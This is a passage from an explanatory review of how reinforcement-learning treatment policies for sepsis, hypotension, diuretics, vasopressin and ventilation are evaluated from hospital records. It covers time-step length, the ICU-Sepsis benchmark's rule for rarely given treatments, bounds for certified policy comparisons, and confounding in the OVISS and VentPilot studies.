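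When Adams and colleagues delayed the effect of treatment in the simulation, the regression's bias stayed near zero as long as the time steps were no longer than the delay. For regression and doubly robust methods, they therefore suggest using the longest step that is still too short for a treatment to change the patient's measurements. They consider six hours plausible for antibiotics. In the records of 9,523 patients with sepsis, their estimates of the harm from delaying antibiotics were similar with steps of one, three and six hours.

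Vasopressors work within minutes, so the same rule would require very short steps. With five-minute steps, a 72-hour stay would have 864 ratios to multiply.

When a patient's dose stays constant for four hours, switching to hourly steps adds three ratios. These do little damage if both the policy and the clinicians almost always continue the current dose, because each ratio is then close to 1. Shorter steps do more damage when they give the policy and the clinicians more chances to differ. In the earlier calculation, 70% agreement at four-hour steps left about 1% of patients still matching the policy after 52 hours. With hourly steps, even 85% agreement would leave only about 0.02%. FQE doesn't multiply ratios, but an hourly version needs four times as many rounds of regression, so errors have more chances to build up.

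Sun and Tang tried to compare time steps of different lengths fairly by testing policies trained at each length on records grouped at every length. To test a four-hour policy on hourly records, they repeated its recommended dose for four hours. To test an hourly policy on four-hour records, they assumed that its first dose continued for all four hours. The table shows the policies trained with a fixed estimate of the behaviour policy. Survival counts as 100 and death as 0, without discounting, so the clinicians' care has a value of 94.09.

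| Policy's step | WIS, hourly records | ESS, hourly records | WIS, eight-hour records | ESS, eight-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 48 | 94.12 | 341 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 47 | 94.13 | 327 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 26 | 92.66 | 311 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 50 | 94.06 | 306 |

The four-hour policy ranks first on hourly records, where it also has the lowest ESS of the four policies, and last on eight-hour records. Some of the change in ranking may reflect real differences between policies, because Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each combination of training and test steps. FQE gave all four policies the same value, 96.66, on eight-hour records, which suggests that their recommendations became almost identical once converted to eight-hour doses.

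The preference for one- and two-hour steps is based on small differences. Across the 16 combinations with the fixed behaviour estimate, only one 95% interval for WIS lies entirely above the clinicians' 94.09, and its lower end is 94.12. One such result in 16 comparisons could easily occur by chance. The FQE intervals are hard to interpret because several don't contain their own estimates. For the one-hour policy on hourly records, for example, the estimate is 94.38 and the interval runs from 94.69 to 94.90.

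Sun and Tang capped each patient's total weight at 1.438 raised to the number of steps, which also complicates the comparison of effective sample sizes (ESS). For a 48-hour stay, the cap allows a weight of about 9 with eight-hour steps and about 37 million with one-hour steps. The much lower ESS on hourly records may therefore come partly from the looser cap and partly from the extra decisions. They also set the minimum acceptable ESS by hand, at 40 for hourly records and 275 for eight-hour records, so the hourly estimates had to meet a much lower standard of precision.

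## The ICU-Sepsis benchmark and treatments that were rarely given

Model-based evaluation works without patients whose treatment matched the policy, but it needs transition probabilities for every treatment in every state, including treatments that clinicians hardly ever gave there. The probabilities for those rare treatments can't be estimated from the records, so whoever builds the model has to choose them. The choice is usually hard to find in the code, and its effect is hard to separate from other errors, such as the chance results that inflated the model's value in the 2018 test. In ICU-Sepsis, a public model of sepsis care, the rule for setting these probabilities is explicit and anyone can replace it.

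### A model in which every policy has an exact value

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the ICU-Sepsis model from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, largely following the design of the AI Clinician. They wanted a standard test problem for reinforcement learning algorithms, one that researchers could download without applying for access to patient data. The model has 713 patient states and the usual 25 dose combinations, in four-hour steps. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the share of patients who survive under it. The length of a stay has no direct effect on that value.

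The whole model is a table of transition probabilities. For any policy, a computer can solve one set of linear equations and get the exact survival rate, with no sampling error and no importance weights. The result is exact only for the patients the table describes, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it to guide medical practice.

The probabilities come from counting recorded transitions, as in the AI Clinician. Choudhary and colleagues estimated them for a treatment in a given state only if clinicians had given it in that state more than 20 times, whereas the AI Clinician used a threshold of five. When they rebuilt the model with the old threshold, the best policy had a survival rate of 96% and an average stay of 24.8 steps, compared with 77% and 13.3 steps in the records. They suspected that this policy chose rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. With the higher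 threshold, the best policy's survival rate fell to 88%.

The higher threshold leaves most of the table empty. Of the 17,825 pairs of state and treatment, only 2,238 have enough records, or about three treatments per state. The other 15,587 rows come from a rule. By default, a rarely logged treatment behaves like the average of the well-logged treatments in the same state:

P(s′ | s, rare treatment) = average over well-logged a′ of P(s′ | s, a′)

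Suppose three treatments are well represented in the records for a state, and 90%, 80% and 70% of patients eventually survive after receiving them. Each of the other 22 treatments then has a survival rate of 80%, the average of the three. That includes the highest dose of both drugs, even if no clinician ever gave it to a patient in that state.

Choudhary and colleagues think an algorithm should not be able to choose rarely logged treatments at all, because nobody knows what would follow. But much standard software requires every action to be available in every state, so they used the averaging rule, which they did not intend as a prediction of what those treatments would do. Under this rule, an algorithm that picks a rare treatment in effect picks one of the well-logged ones at random. They considered sending such patients to the death state instead, but rejected the idea because it would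 fabricate an outcome. It would also distort comparisons between algorithms, since a large part of each algorithm's early progress would be learning to avoid the rare treatments.

This is a sensible design for comparing learning algorithms. It causes trouble when people read the scores as values of treatment policies.

### Random dosing as good as the clinicians

Under the default rule, a policy that chooses among all 25 treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the clinicians' policy. The rates are this close because most random choices land on rarely logged treatments, and the rule replaces each of them with something clinicians commonly did. Random dosing also scored well in the study by Luo and colleagues, but for a different reason: a single survivor had nearly all the weight. PyPI's *The ICU-Sepsis Environment*, the download page for the first version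 of the software, lists 0.78 for both policies and does not mention the averaging.

The near-tie affects how to interpret other results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) reported a survival rate of 78.4% on ICU-Sepsis, with a spread of 1.8 points, for a method that also aims to follow treatment guidelines. The paper called this rate competitive, but random dosing achieves about the same rate under the default rule. The paper's main claim, however, concerned guideline violations.

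*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used a program that checks every possible policy to derive "hard bounds" on survival in ICU-Sepsis of 0.633 and 0.8751. Both bounds are correct for the completed table, but they reflect only well-logged treatments, because the averaging rule gives each rare treatment the average effect of the well-logged ones. If rare treatments were dangerous, survival could fall far below 0.633, and if some of them were very good, it could exceed 0.8751.

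Researchers also use the model as a known truth for testing off-policy estimators. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) do this in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* and call the setting semi-synthetic. Such a test can show whether an estimator recovers the values in the table, but those values depend partly on the rule when the target policy gives rare treatments.

### Changing the rule

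Version 2 of the software also offers the rule that Choudhary and colleagues had rejected, under which any rarely logged treatment leads to death. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) evaluated the same policies under both rules. The table gives survival rates for six of these policies. BCQ and IQL are two of the learning algorithms that Luo and colleagues tested. "Masked" means that the final policy cannot choose rarely logged treatments.

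| Policy | Rare treatments lead to death | Rare treatments are average | Highest possible | Patients given a rare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-logged treatments | 0.8751 | 0.8751 | 0.8751 | 0% |
| BCQ, masked | 0.8034 | 0.8034 | 0.8034 | 0% |
| IQL, unmasked | 0.7801 | 0.7906 | 0.7950 | 1.5% |
| BCQ, unmasked | 0.7050 | 0.8015 | 0.8382 | 13.3% |
| Clinicians | 0.4158 | 0.7818 | 0.8920 | 47.6% |
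| Random | 0.0084 | 0.7801 | 0.9973 | 98.9% |

Under the death rule, random dosing's score falls from 0.780 to 0.008, because almost every patient soon receives a treatment that clinicians seldom gave in that state, and the rule counts those patients as dead. The clinicians' score falls from 0.782 to 0.416. Only about 12% of their decisions were rare for the patient's state, but a stay contains many decisions, so nearly half of all patients receive at least one rare treatment.

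That is plainly wrong for the clinicians, because real patients received these treatments and 77% of the whole cohort survived. Each rare treatment has too few records in its own state for a separate estimate, but many patients received such treatments overall, and most of them must have lived. Alif and colleagues therefore call the death rule a stress test and point out that a rarely given treatment need not be unsafe. A new policy has no overall survival rate to narrow the range in this way.

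### The bracketing theorem

What do the well-logged rows imply about a policy, whatever the truth about the others? Because survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the answer comes down to a short sum. Let p be the share of patients who receive at least one rarely logged treatment under the policy, and let q be the share of those patients who survive. Then:

V = V(death) + p × q

V(death) is the policy's value under the death rule. It counts the patients who survive without ever receiving a rare treatment. The well-logged rows alone determine both V(death) and p, because a patient's course up to the first rare treatment doesn't depend on the missing rows. Only q is unknown. The death rule sets it to 0, and if every one of these patients survived it would be 1, so:

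V(death) ≤ V ≤ V(death) + p

These limits hold without any assumption about rarely given treatments. For unmasked BCQ they are 0.705 and 0.838, and for random dosing they cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

A tighter upper limit requires what Alif and colleagues call *no hidden benefit*. Suppose a patient receives a rare treatment once and the policy then continues as before. The assumption is that the patient does no better, on average, than after one of the well-logged treatments chosen at random. In symbols, for every rare treatment a that the policy might give in state s:

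sum over s′ of [ P*(s′ | s, a) × V̄(s′) ] ≤ sum over s′ of [ P̄(s′ | s, a) × V̄(s′) ]

P* is the true transition probability, P̄ is the one from the averaging rule, and V̄(s′) is the policy's value from state s′ onwards under the averaging rule, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. If the inequality holds at every step, replacing rare treatments with the average can only raise the policy's value or leave it unchanged. The theorem is then:

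V(death) ≤ V ≤ V(average)

Alif and colleagues also proved that this interval cannot be narrower. Every value in it is possible if rare treatments behave like common ones but carry additional risk of death.

Nobody can check the assumption from the table. It is safe if a treatment is rare because clinicians know that it harms such patients. But these records come from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and a treatment may be rare there because of local habits. Other assumptions can also narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that expected outcomes change smoothly, which limits how much the expected outcome of an untried case can differ from those of similar cases in the data. For vasopressors, that might mean assuming that neighbouring dose levels have similar effects, which someone would also have to defend.

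To show that one policy is better than another, Alif and colleagues compare the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second:

Policy 1 is better if V(death) of policy 1 > V(average) of policy 2

They call such a comparison *certified*. It assumes that policy 2 has no hidden benefit, but makes no assumption about policy 1. A certificate without any assumptions uses V(death) + p instead of V(average) on the right-hand side.

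### Masked against unmasked BCQ

Masked BCQ never gives a rare treatment, so its value is 0.8034 under any rule. If rare treatments have no hidden benefit, unmasked BCQ reaches at most 0.8015, so the masked version is certified as better. Without that assumption, the unmasked version's value could be as high as 0.8382, and the masked version can't be certified as better.

Under the averaging rule, about 72.5% of the patients who receive a rare treatment from unmasked BCQ survive. By the calculation above, unmasked BCQ would be the better policy if the true figure were above 73.9%. Clinical records could hardly rule out a difference of 1.4 percentage points even for a common treatment.

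Alif and colleagues express this fragility as a *breakdown value*. Unmasked BCQ could have a hidden benefit of at most 0.8382 − 0.8015 = 0.0367. The masked version leads by only 0.0019, so the claim that it is better fails once the hidden benefit exceeds about 5% of that maximum. The lead is also about as large as the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.0016 to 0.0018 for the two versions. By contrast, the best policy using only well-logged treatments, at 0.8751, beats unmasked BCQ without any assumption about hidden benefit.

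### How many comparisons hold

Alif and colleagues then generated 50 datasets of 10,000 simulated patients each from ICU-Sepsis. They ran 20 learning methods on each dataset, producing 50 policies, and compared the policies in pairs. They certified 72.9% of the pairs with the assumption and 53.5% without it.

Those percentages are high because most certified pairs consist of two policies that never give a rare treatment, and the rule cannot affect such a pair. Among pairs in which at least one policy gives rare treatments, only 6.6% were certified without the assumption and 46.3% with it. For half of the claims that needed the assumption, a hidden benefit of 9% of its maximum or less would be enough to make the claim fail. For unmasked BCQ, 9% of the maximum is about a third of a percentage point of survival.

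Without the assumption, no policy was certified to beat the clinicians, or even random dosing. The best policy's 0.8751 is below the clinicians' upper limit of 0.8920. The well-logged rows contain almost no information about what random dosing would do, so the lack of a certified winner over it doesn't make it a serious candidate. The default score of 0.780 comes from the rule.

Under both rules, the best policy that gives only common treatments does as well as any other policy. With averaging, any policy that gives rare treatments has an exact equivalent that gives only common ones, and with the death rule, a rare treatment is never better than a common one. ICU-Sepsis therefore can never show that restricting an algorithm to common treatments causes more deaths, even if it does in real patients.

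### Tests against a known truth

ICU-Sepsis has no true values for the missing rows, so Alif and colleagues tested their method on simulators. One was the sepsis simulator from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which has 606 patient states. Tang and Wiens had already ranked policies in this simulator. Alif and colleagues simulated 2,000 or 10,000 hospital patients, built a benchmark from their records the way ICU-Sepsis was built, and compared every certified claim with the true ranking.

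They first gave the benchmark the true transition probabilities for the well-logged treatments, so that only the missing rows could cause errors. None of the 152,237 certified claims was wrong. Of these, 110,330 needed no assumption, so the theorem guarantees them and their correctness is a check on the code. The other 41,907 relied on the assumption that there was no hidden benefit.

That assumption was easy to satisfy in most versions of the simulator, because the simulated doctors nearly always chose the best treatment, so the treatments they seldom gave were mostly worse. In a harder version, the doctors rarely gave vasopressors even when these would have helped, but this version also produced no false claims. The researchers could make the assumption fail in randomly generated decision problems, some of which gave the rare actions a built-in advantage. In those problems, 2,342 of the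 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value helped identify claims at risk of being wrong, since only 3% of the claims that could tolerate more than half of the maximum hidden benefit were wrong.

The builders of a real benchmark also have to estimate the well-logged rows. When Alif and colleagues did so, 10.6% of the certified claims in the sepsis simulator were wrong, as were 9.2% in the random problems. Most of these mistakes concerned two policies that never gave rare treatments. In the sepsis simulator, 14.4% of the claims about these policies were wrong, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Neither policy uses the missing rows, so those rows cannot explain these errors. The errors come from chance variation in the counts, which can also mislead a learning algorithm about common treatments.

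With estimated rows, certification was no more accurate than a much simpler approach, which used the death rule alone and claimed the same number of pairs, choosing those with the largest differences in value. In the sepsis simulator, 9.0% of the simpler approach's claims were wrong, slightly fewer than with certification. Certification therefore protects against one source of error, which was the smaller one in these tests.

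Grouping patients into coarse states caused more errors. In one version, the simulated doctors could see whether a patient had diabetes but the benchmark's states left it out, and 43.7% of certified claims were wrong. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients into clusters, and nobody knows what information those clusters leave out, so its error rate could be higher than the one in ten found in the simulators.

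### Reporting an interval instead of a score

For benchmarks that fill in missing treatments by rule, Alif and colleagues propose four steps:

1. For every policy, report the values under both rules, the share of patients who receive a rare treatment, and the upper limit that needs no assumption.
2. Present comparisons that need no assumption as independent of the rule. List those that assume no hidden benefit separately, with their breakdown values, and mark all others as decided by the rule.
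3. Publish both rules, the list of well-logged pairs and the number of records behind each, where data agreements allow.
4. Estimate the errors from limited data and from the construction of the states separately, because the intervals do not include them.

The first three steps take little work, since the software already provides both rules and the calculations are exact. If Choudhary and colleagues had followed them, their table of baseline results would have listed random dosing as 0.008 to 0.780 instead of 0.78, and few readers would have concluded that it matched the clinicians.

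No good method exists yet for the fourth step. Alif and colleagues tried resampling the simulated hospital records and widening the intervals accordingly. Across seven test settings, the share of wrong claims fell from 11.0% to 2.4%, but the share of pairs they could certify also fell, from 80.2% to 49.6%. Resampling also carries no guarantee. They then calculated intervals with guaranteed 95% coverage. With up to 10,000 patients, those intervals spanned at least 94% of the possible range on average, and the researchers could not certify any pair.

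## Policies limited to choices clinicians already make, from hypotension to vasopressin

In ICU-Sepsis, a policy that gives only common treatments has the same value no matter which rule fills the empty rows. Real hospital records also contain better evidence about such policies, so retrospective evaluation is most reliable for them, especially if they make only a few decisions per patient and leave the rest to clinicians.

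### How deferring to clinicians raises the effective sample size

When a policy leaves a decision to the patient's clinicians, the target and behaviour probabilities for that step are identical, so their ratio is 1 and the step doesn't change the patient's weight. Only steps where the policy prescribes a treatment can remove patients from the estimate.

If clinicians have a 50% chance of giving the prescribed treatment at each of two such steps, a quarter of patients match at both. Each of these patients has a weight of 4, so the effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of matching patients. The table gives the expected number out of 1,000 patients with stays of 13 steps.

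| Clinicians' agreement with the policy | Policy decides 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | All 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 490 | 168 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 31 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 0.3 | Almost 0 |

In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe illustrate the same relationship for ventilator settings. Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the learned ventilation policy differs greatly from what clinicians do.

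Deferring to clinicians also weakens the assumptions behind the estimate. At a step left to clinicians, researchers don't have to know why the clinicians chose as they did, because future patients would receive the same kind of judgement. An unrecorded reason for treatment can therefore bias the estimate only through the steps that the policy decides. This advantage disappears if software replaces the clinicians and picks treatments at random, at the clinicians' average rates, because it would ignore whatever the clinicians saw at the bedside.

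### Nineteen decisions about low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, applied this principle to policies for treating low blood pressure. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into hourly steps, with four possible treatments: none, fluids, vasopressors, or both. For each hour with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, they found similar patients and counted a treatment as an option if at least 20 of those patients had received it. Hours with two or more options became decision points, which the researchers grouped into 19 *decision regions*. Outside these regions, the policies follow usual practice.

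The team learned three policies, each from a different reward, and compared them on the same score. The score subtracts up to 1 point at each step for low blood pressure and 1 point at the end if the patient died.

| Policy | WIS | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Learned from blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Learned from predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Learned from survival | −0.30 | 705 |

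Every weight is 1 under current practice, so the effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of stays, apparently 1,000 in each bootstrap sample. The learned policies had an ESS 70% to 79% as large. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier policies learned from the same data, which had an ESS of a few hundred or less.

Part of the improvement may come from capping the weights at the 95th percentile. If 960 of 1,000 patients have a weight of 1 and the other 40 have a weight of 20, the ESS is 183. The cap lowers those 40 weights to 1 and raises the ESS to 1,000, but the estimate is then just the average outcome under the clinicians' care. The study reports only one set of ESS figures, so the cap's effect is unclear.

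The rise from −0.67 to −0.30 also mostly reflects blood pressure. About 11% of patients in the dataset died, so preventing every death would add only about 0.11 to the score. The remaining 0.26 must come from higher pressures or fewer steps with a penalty, neither of which guarantees that more patients would survive.

How the researchers defined treatments could also favour some options. They merged consecutive hours in one region into a single decision and labelled it with everything the patient received in that time. A patient who recovers after fluids counts as "fluids only", while one who doesn't respond and later needs a vasopressor counts as "both". The label therefore depends partly on how the patient responded, as with the timing errors described earlier, and this makes fluids alone look better than they are.

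One clear advantage of a policy with 19 decisions is that a clinician can read all of it. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the learned policies recommended no treatment. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had seen similar advice for their sickest patients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so the records showed little benefit from treating them. A clinician who reads the policy can reject such a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

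Zhang and colleagues also read the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. The notes contained plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular choices. The team presents its policies as suggestions for further investigation and does not claim that they are correct.

### Two groups of patients and a diuretic

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a policy for an even simpler choice, whether to give a loop diuretic each day for up to eight days. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which helps patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs. The researchers took each day's state from the previous day's records, which avoids look-ahead bias.

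The policy was learned from 29,765 hospital stays in Michigan between 2015 and 2018, and tested on 6,805 stays from 2019. It covers 60 patient states. It defers to clinicians in 36 of them, where the model predicted little difference between the two choices, and recommends what most clinicians did in another 22. It goes against the majority in only two states, where it always recommends a diuretic and clinicians gave one about 35% of the time.

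| Test patients | Mortality under clinicians | Estimated mortality under the policy | Reduction (95% interval), percentage points | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.1) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 who entered either divergent state | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

When Lee and colleagues removed the deferral, none of the policies they learned reached an ESS of 10% of the validation patients. With deferral, a typical patient in the smaller group faced the contested decision only once or twice, since the 2,152 stays contained 2,940 days in the two states. With 35% agreement, about a third of patients remain after one such decision and an eighth after two. The reported ESS of 26% falls between those figures.

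The two divergent states seem to account for nearly all of the estimated benefit. Patients who entered them made up 32% of the test set, and 32% of 1.6 percentage points is about 0.5, the whole estimated reduction. The policy's advice in the other 22 states may therefore make care more uniform without saving lives. The main clinical question is then whether patients in the two divergent states should get a diuretic more often. These patients were somewhat older than average, with mildly impaired kidneys and signs of excess fluid.

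Lee and colleagues say an ESS of 550 gives high confidence in the estimate. That ESS is very good for this field, but deaths were rare. At a mortality of 2.2%, 550 patients correspond to about 12 deaths, and the researchers' 95% interval for mortality under the policy runs from 1.1% to 3.5%.

### What a restricted policy gives up

Restricting a policy to choices clinicians already make limits how much it can achieve. Even if the policy prevented every death among the patients who entered the two divergent states, overall mortality would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. A restricted policy also can't recommend a good treatment that clinicians have never tried.

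Confounding remains, and researchers may even end up with more of it when they look for patients who seem alike in the record but received different treatments. Sometimes the treatments differ because of habit, as when two consultants trained at different hospitals, and the records then resemble a small experiment. In other cases they differ because the clinicians noticed something that isn't in the record. Both kinds of variation produce a high ESS.

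Suppose 1,000 patients in a divergent state face one decision, and diuretics make no difference to survival. Of these patients, 100 have an unrecorded problem that leads every doctor to withhold the drug, and 18 of these 100 die. Of the other 900, 20 die, and doctors give a diuretic to 350 chosen at random. Mortality is 3.8% overall and 2.2% among treated patients, so WIS would estimate exactly the reduction in the table, with an ESS of 350, even though the drug has no effect on survival.

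This example doesn't show that the diuretic result is wrong. Lee and colleagues chose their variables with a clinician and found similar improvements with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a model-based estimate and a weighted doubly robust estimate. But all four methods would make the same mistake in the example, and they acknowledge that some confounding may remain. Data on which doctor was on duty could help, because doctors' schedules usually don't depend on a patient's condition.

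### When to start vasopressin

The best-known recent study of this kind appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. Vasopressin is a hormone that clinicians add when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, the 2021 guideline suggests adding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a threshold based on expert practice rather than randomised trials.

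In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a better rule for when to start vasopressin. They derived it from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and validated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. (A summary by the European intensive-care society ESICM, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), gives 277 hospitals, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 227.) The rule gives an hourly recommendation on whether to start the drug, for up to 120 hours. The table compares the rule with practice in the 10,217 external patients.

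| | Clinicians | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to starting | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

Although the choice is narrow, the rule differs greatly from usual care. It would give vasopressin to about 5,700 more of these patients than clinicians did. Among the 2,362 patients who received the drug and for whom the rule recommended it, clinicians started it in the recommended hour for only 338 (14%).

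Even if all 338 patients were in the external cohorts, each would have to represent about 26 of the 8,884 patients whom the rule would treat. That is little support, but far more than in the 2018 sepsis test, because a patient starts vasopressin only once. If clinicians have a 5% chance of starting it in any given hour, a patient who starts in the fourth hour has a weight of 1 ÷ (0.95³ × 0.05), or about 23, compared with 20 for a patient who starts in the first. With equal weights and the external cohorts' mortality of 41%, 338 patients would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Unequal weights would make it wider, and the article does not report an effective sample size.

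The estimated value was 31 points higher under the rule than under the clinicians' care (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian validation patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

These points do not correspond to a number of lives saved. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a detailed critical appraisal, lists the rewards as −20 for death, +1 for each hour survived, and further points for improvements in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. On that scale, preventing every death in the external cohorts would add about 8 points, and most of the 31 points would have to come from something else. The published figure probably uses a different scale, however, because Kalimouttou and colleagues report a difference of 29 for the mortality part of the reward alone.

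The Bottom Line points out that the reward gives a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours the same score as one who dies there after 44 hours. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they used two-hour time steps.

The Bottom Line also criticizes how the rule was learned, because the algorithm could choose, without penalty, actions that clinicians had never taken in a given situation. Even a policy with only two actions to choose from can choose a rare one, because starting vasopressin may be routine in severe shock but very rare in mild shock.

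### Patients whose care agreed with the rule

The widely reported mortality result comes from a separate analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared, hour by hour, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule and patients whose treatment didn't, using a weighted regression to adjust for recorded differences. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds ratio measures that association, whereas WIS estimates the average reward if everyone followed the rule. The plots of mortality against distance from the recommended dose measured the same kind of association more crudely, and in 2018 they looked favourable even for random dosing.

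An unrecorded difference between patients can easily produce an odds ratio of this size. The OVISS data did not include when doctors had dealt with the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients whose source has been dealt with die, as do 55 of another 100 who are still waiting. Suppose also that vasopressin has no effect in either group, and that treatment agrees with the rule for 60 patients in the first group and 40 in the second.

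| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment agrees with the rule | 100 | 18 + 22 = 40 |
| Treatment differs from the rule | 100 | 12 + 33 = 45 |

The odds ratio is (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (45 ÷ 55), which is 0.81.

Severity at the time of treatment could act in the same way. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes research suggesting that how sick patients are when they start vasopressin matters more than how early they start. Mortality exceeded 50% among those who already needed high doses of norepinephrine or had lactic acidosis. Patients who start vasopressin while on low doses of norepinephrine, as the OVISS rule recommends, may do better because they are less ill. The regression adjusted for norepinephrine dose and lactate, but only as hourly summaries, while doctors at the bedside can see whether a patient is improving or getting worse.

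Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways, including calculating an E-value of 1.46. This value follows the standard method, unlike the 18.37 in the stroke study. It is low enough that a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the result. The same method gives only about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, 0.91.

The study also included two tests that should have found no effect. The first looked for an association between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found none. This is weak reassurance, because sicker patients are more likely to die, but there is no reason to expect their deaths to fall in odd-numbered hours. The second test replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with this arbitrary rule was not associated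 with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more useful because it counts against the idea that patients of prompt doctors simply do better, but it doesn't rule out hidden differences between patients at the moments when the learned rule recommends starting.

The result for kidney treatment is harder to believe. When treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment were less than half as high (odds ratio 0.47). VANISH, a randomised trial of early vasopressin, found no increase in days free of kidney failure, although it could not exclude an important effect. The interval for the odds ratio is also very narrow, from 0.46 to 0.49. About 1,470 external patients began kidney replacement therapy after the onset of shock, and with that many events the interval should be at least as wide as 0.42 to 0.52.

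*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, also finds the benefit larger than expected and advises caution. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the pooled risk ratio for death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). At a mortality of 41%, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88. But most of the trials did not test when to start the drug, so better timing could in principle have a larger effect than the drug had on average.

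In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS shows that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, but not that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. She is right to be cautious about reinforcement learning, but confounding leaves the benefit of earlier vasopressin unproven too. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves say that confounding may have obscured the true effects and that bedside use requires randomised trials.

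A later analysis, *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock*, found lower mortality when patients started vasopressin within 6 hours rather than between 6 and 24 hours, with odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.81 in two databases. Both databases were also part of the OVISS validation, so this is not independent confirmation. Because the analysis included only patients who received vasopressin within a day, it provides no evidence about the many patients who never received it but would have under the rule.

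The randomised trial VASSPR, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, may settle part of the question. In it, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies in random order. One recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommends it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. A lower death rate with the early strategy would support the general direction of the OVISS rule, but the trial does not test the rule itself, which also depends on time, SOFA score and lactate.

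### Ventilator-free days in VentPilot

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, also has evidence of both kinds. Its developers built it from the records of 3,002 adults at a hospital in Seoul and tested it on records from 283 adults at the same hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. They published their results in October 2026. Azra Bihorac, a critical-care researcher who works on similar methods, examined the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

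After weighting for recorded differences, the developers found that closer agreement with VentPilot's advice was associated with 5.0 extra ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 at the Mayo Clinic. FQE also estimated a higher value for VentPilot than for the clinicians' decisions. This estimate is in units of the study's reward, so it does not mean that using the system would give patients 5.0 or 3.1 extra days.

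Bihorac notes that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. For example, doctors reduce ventilator support as patients recover. If a system also tends to recommend low support for patients who look stable, recovering patients' treatment will match its recommendations most often, even if the advice has no effect. FQE can have the same bias when the record doesn't fully capture recovery, so favourable results from both analyses are weaker evidence than they seem. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

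### Following an estimate with a trial

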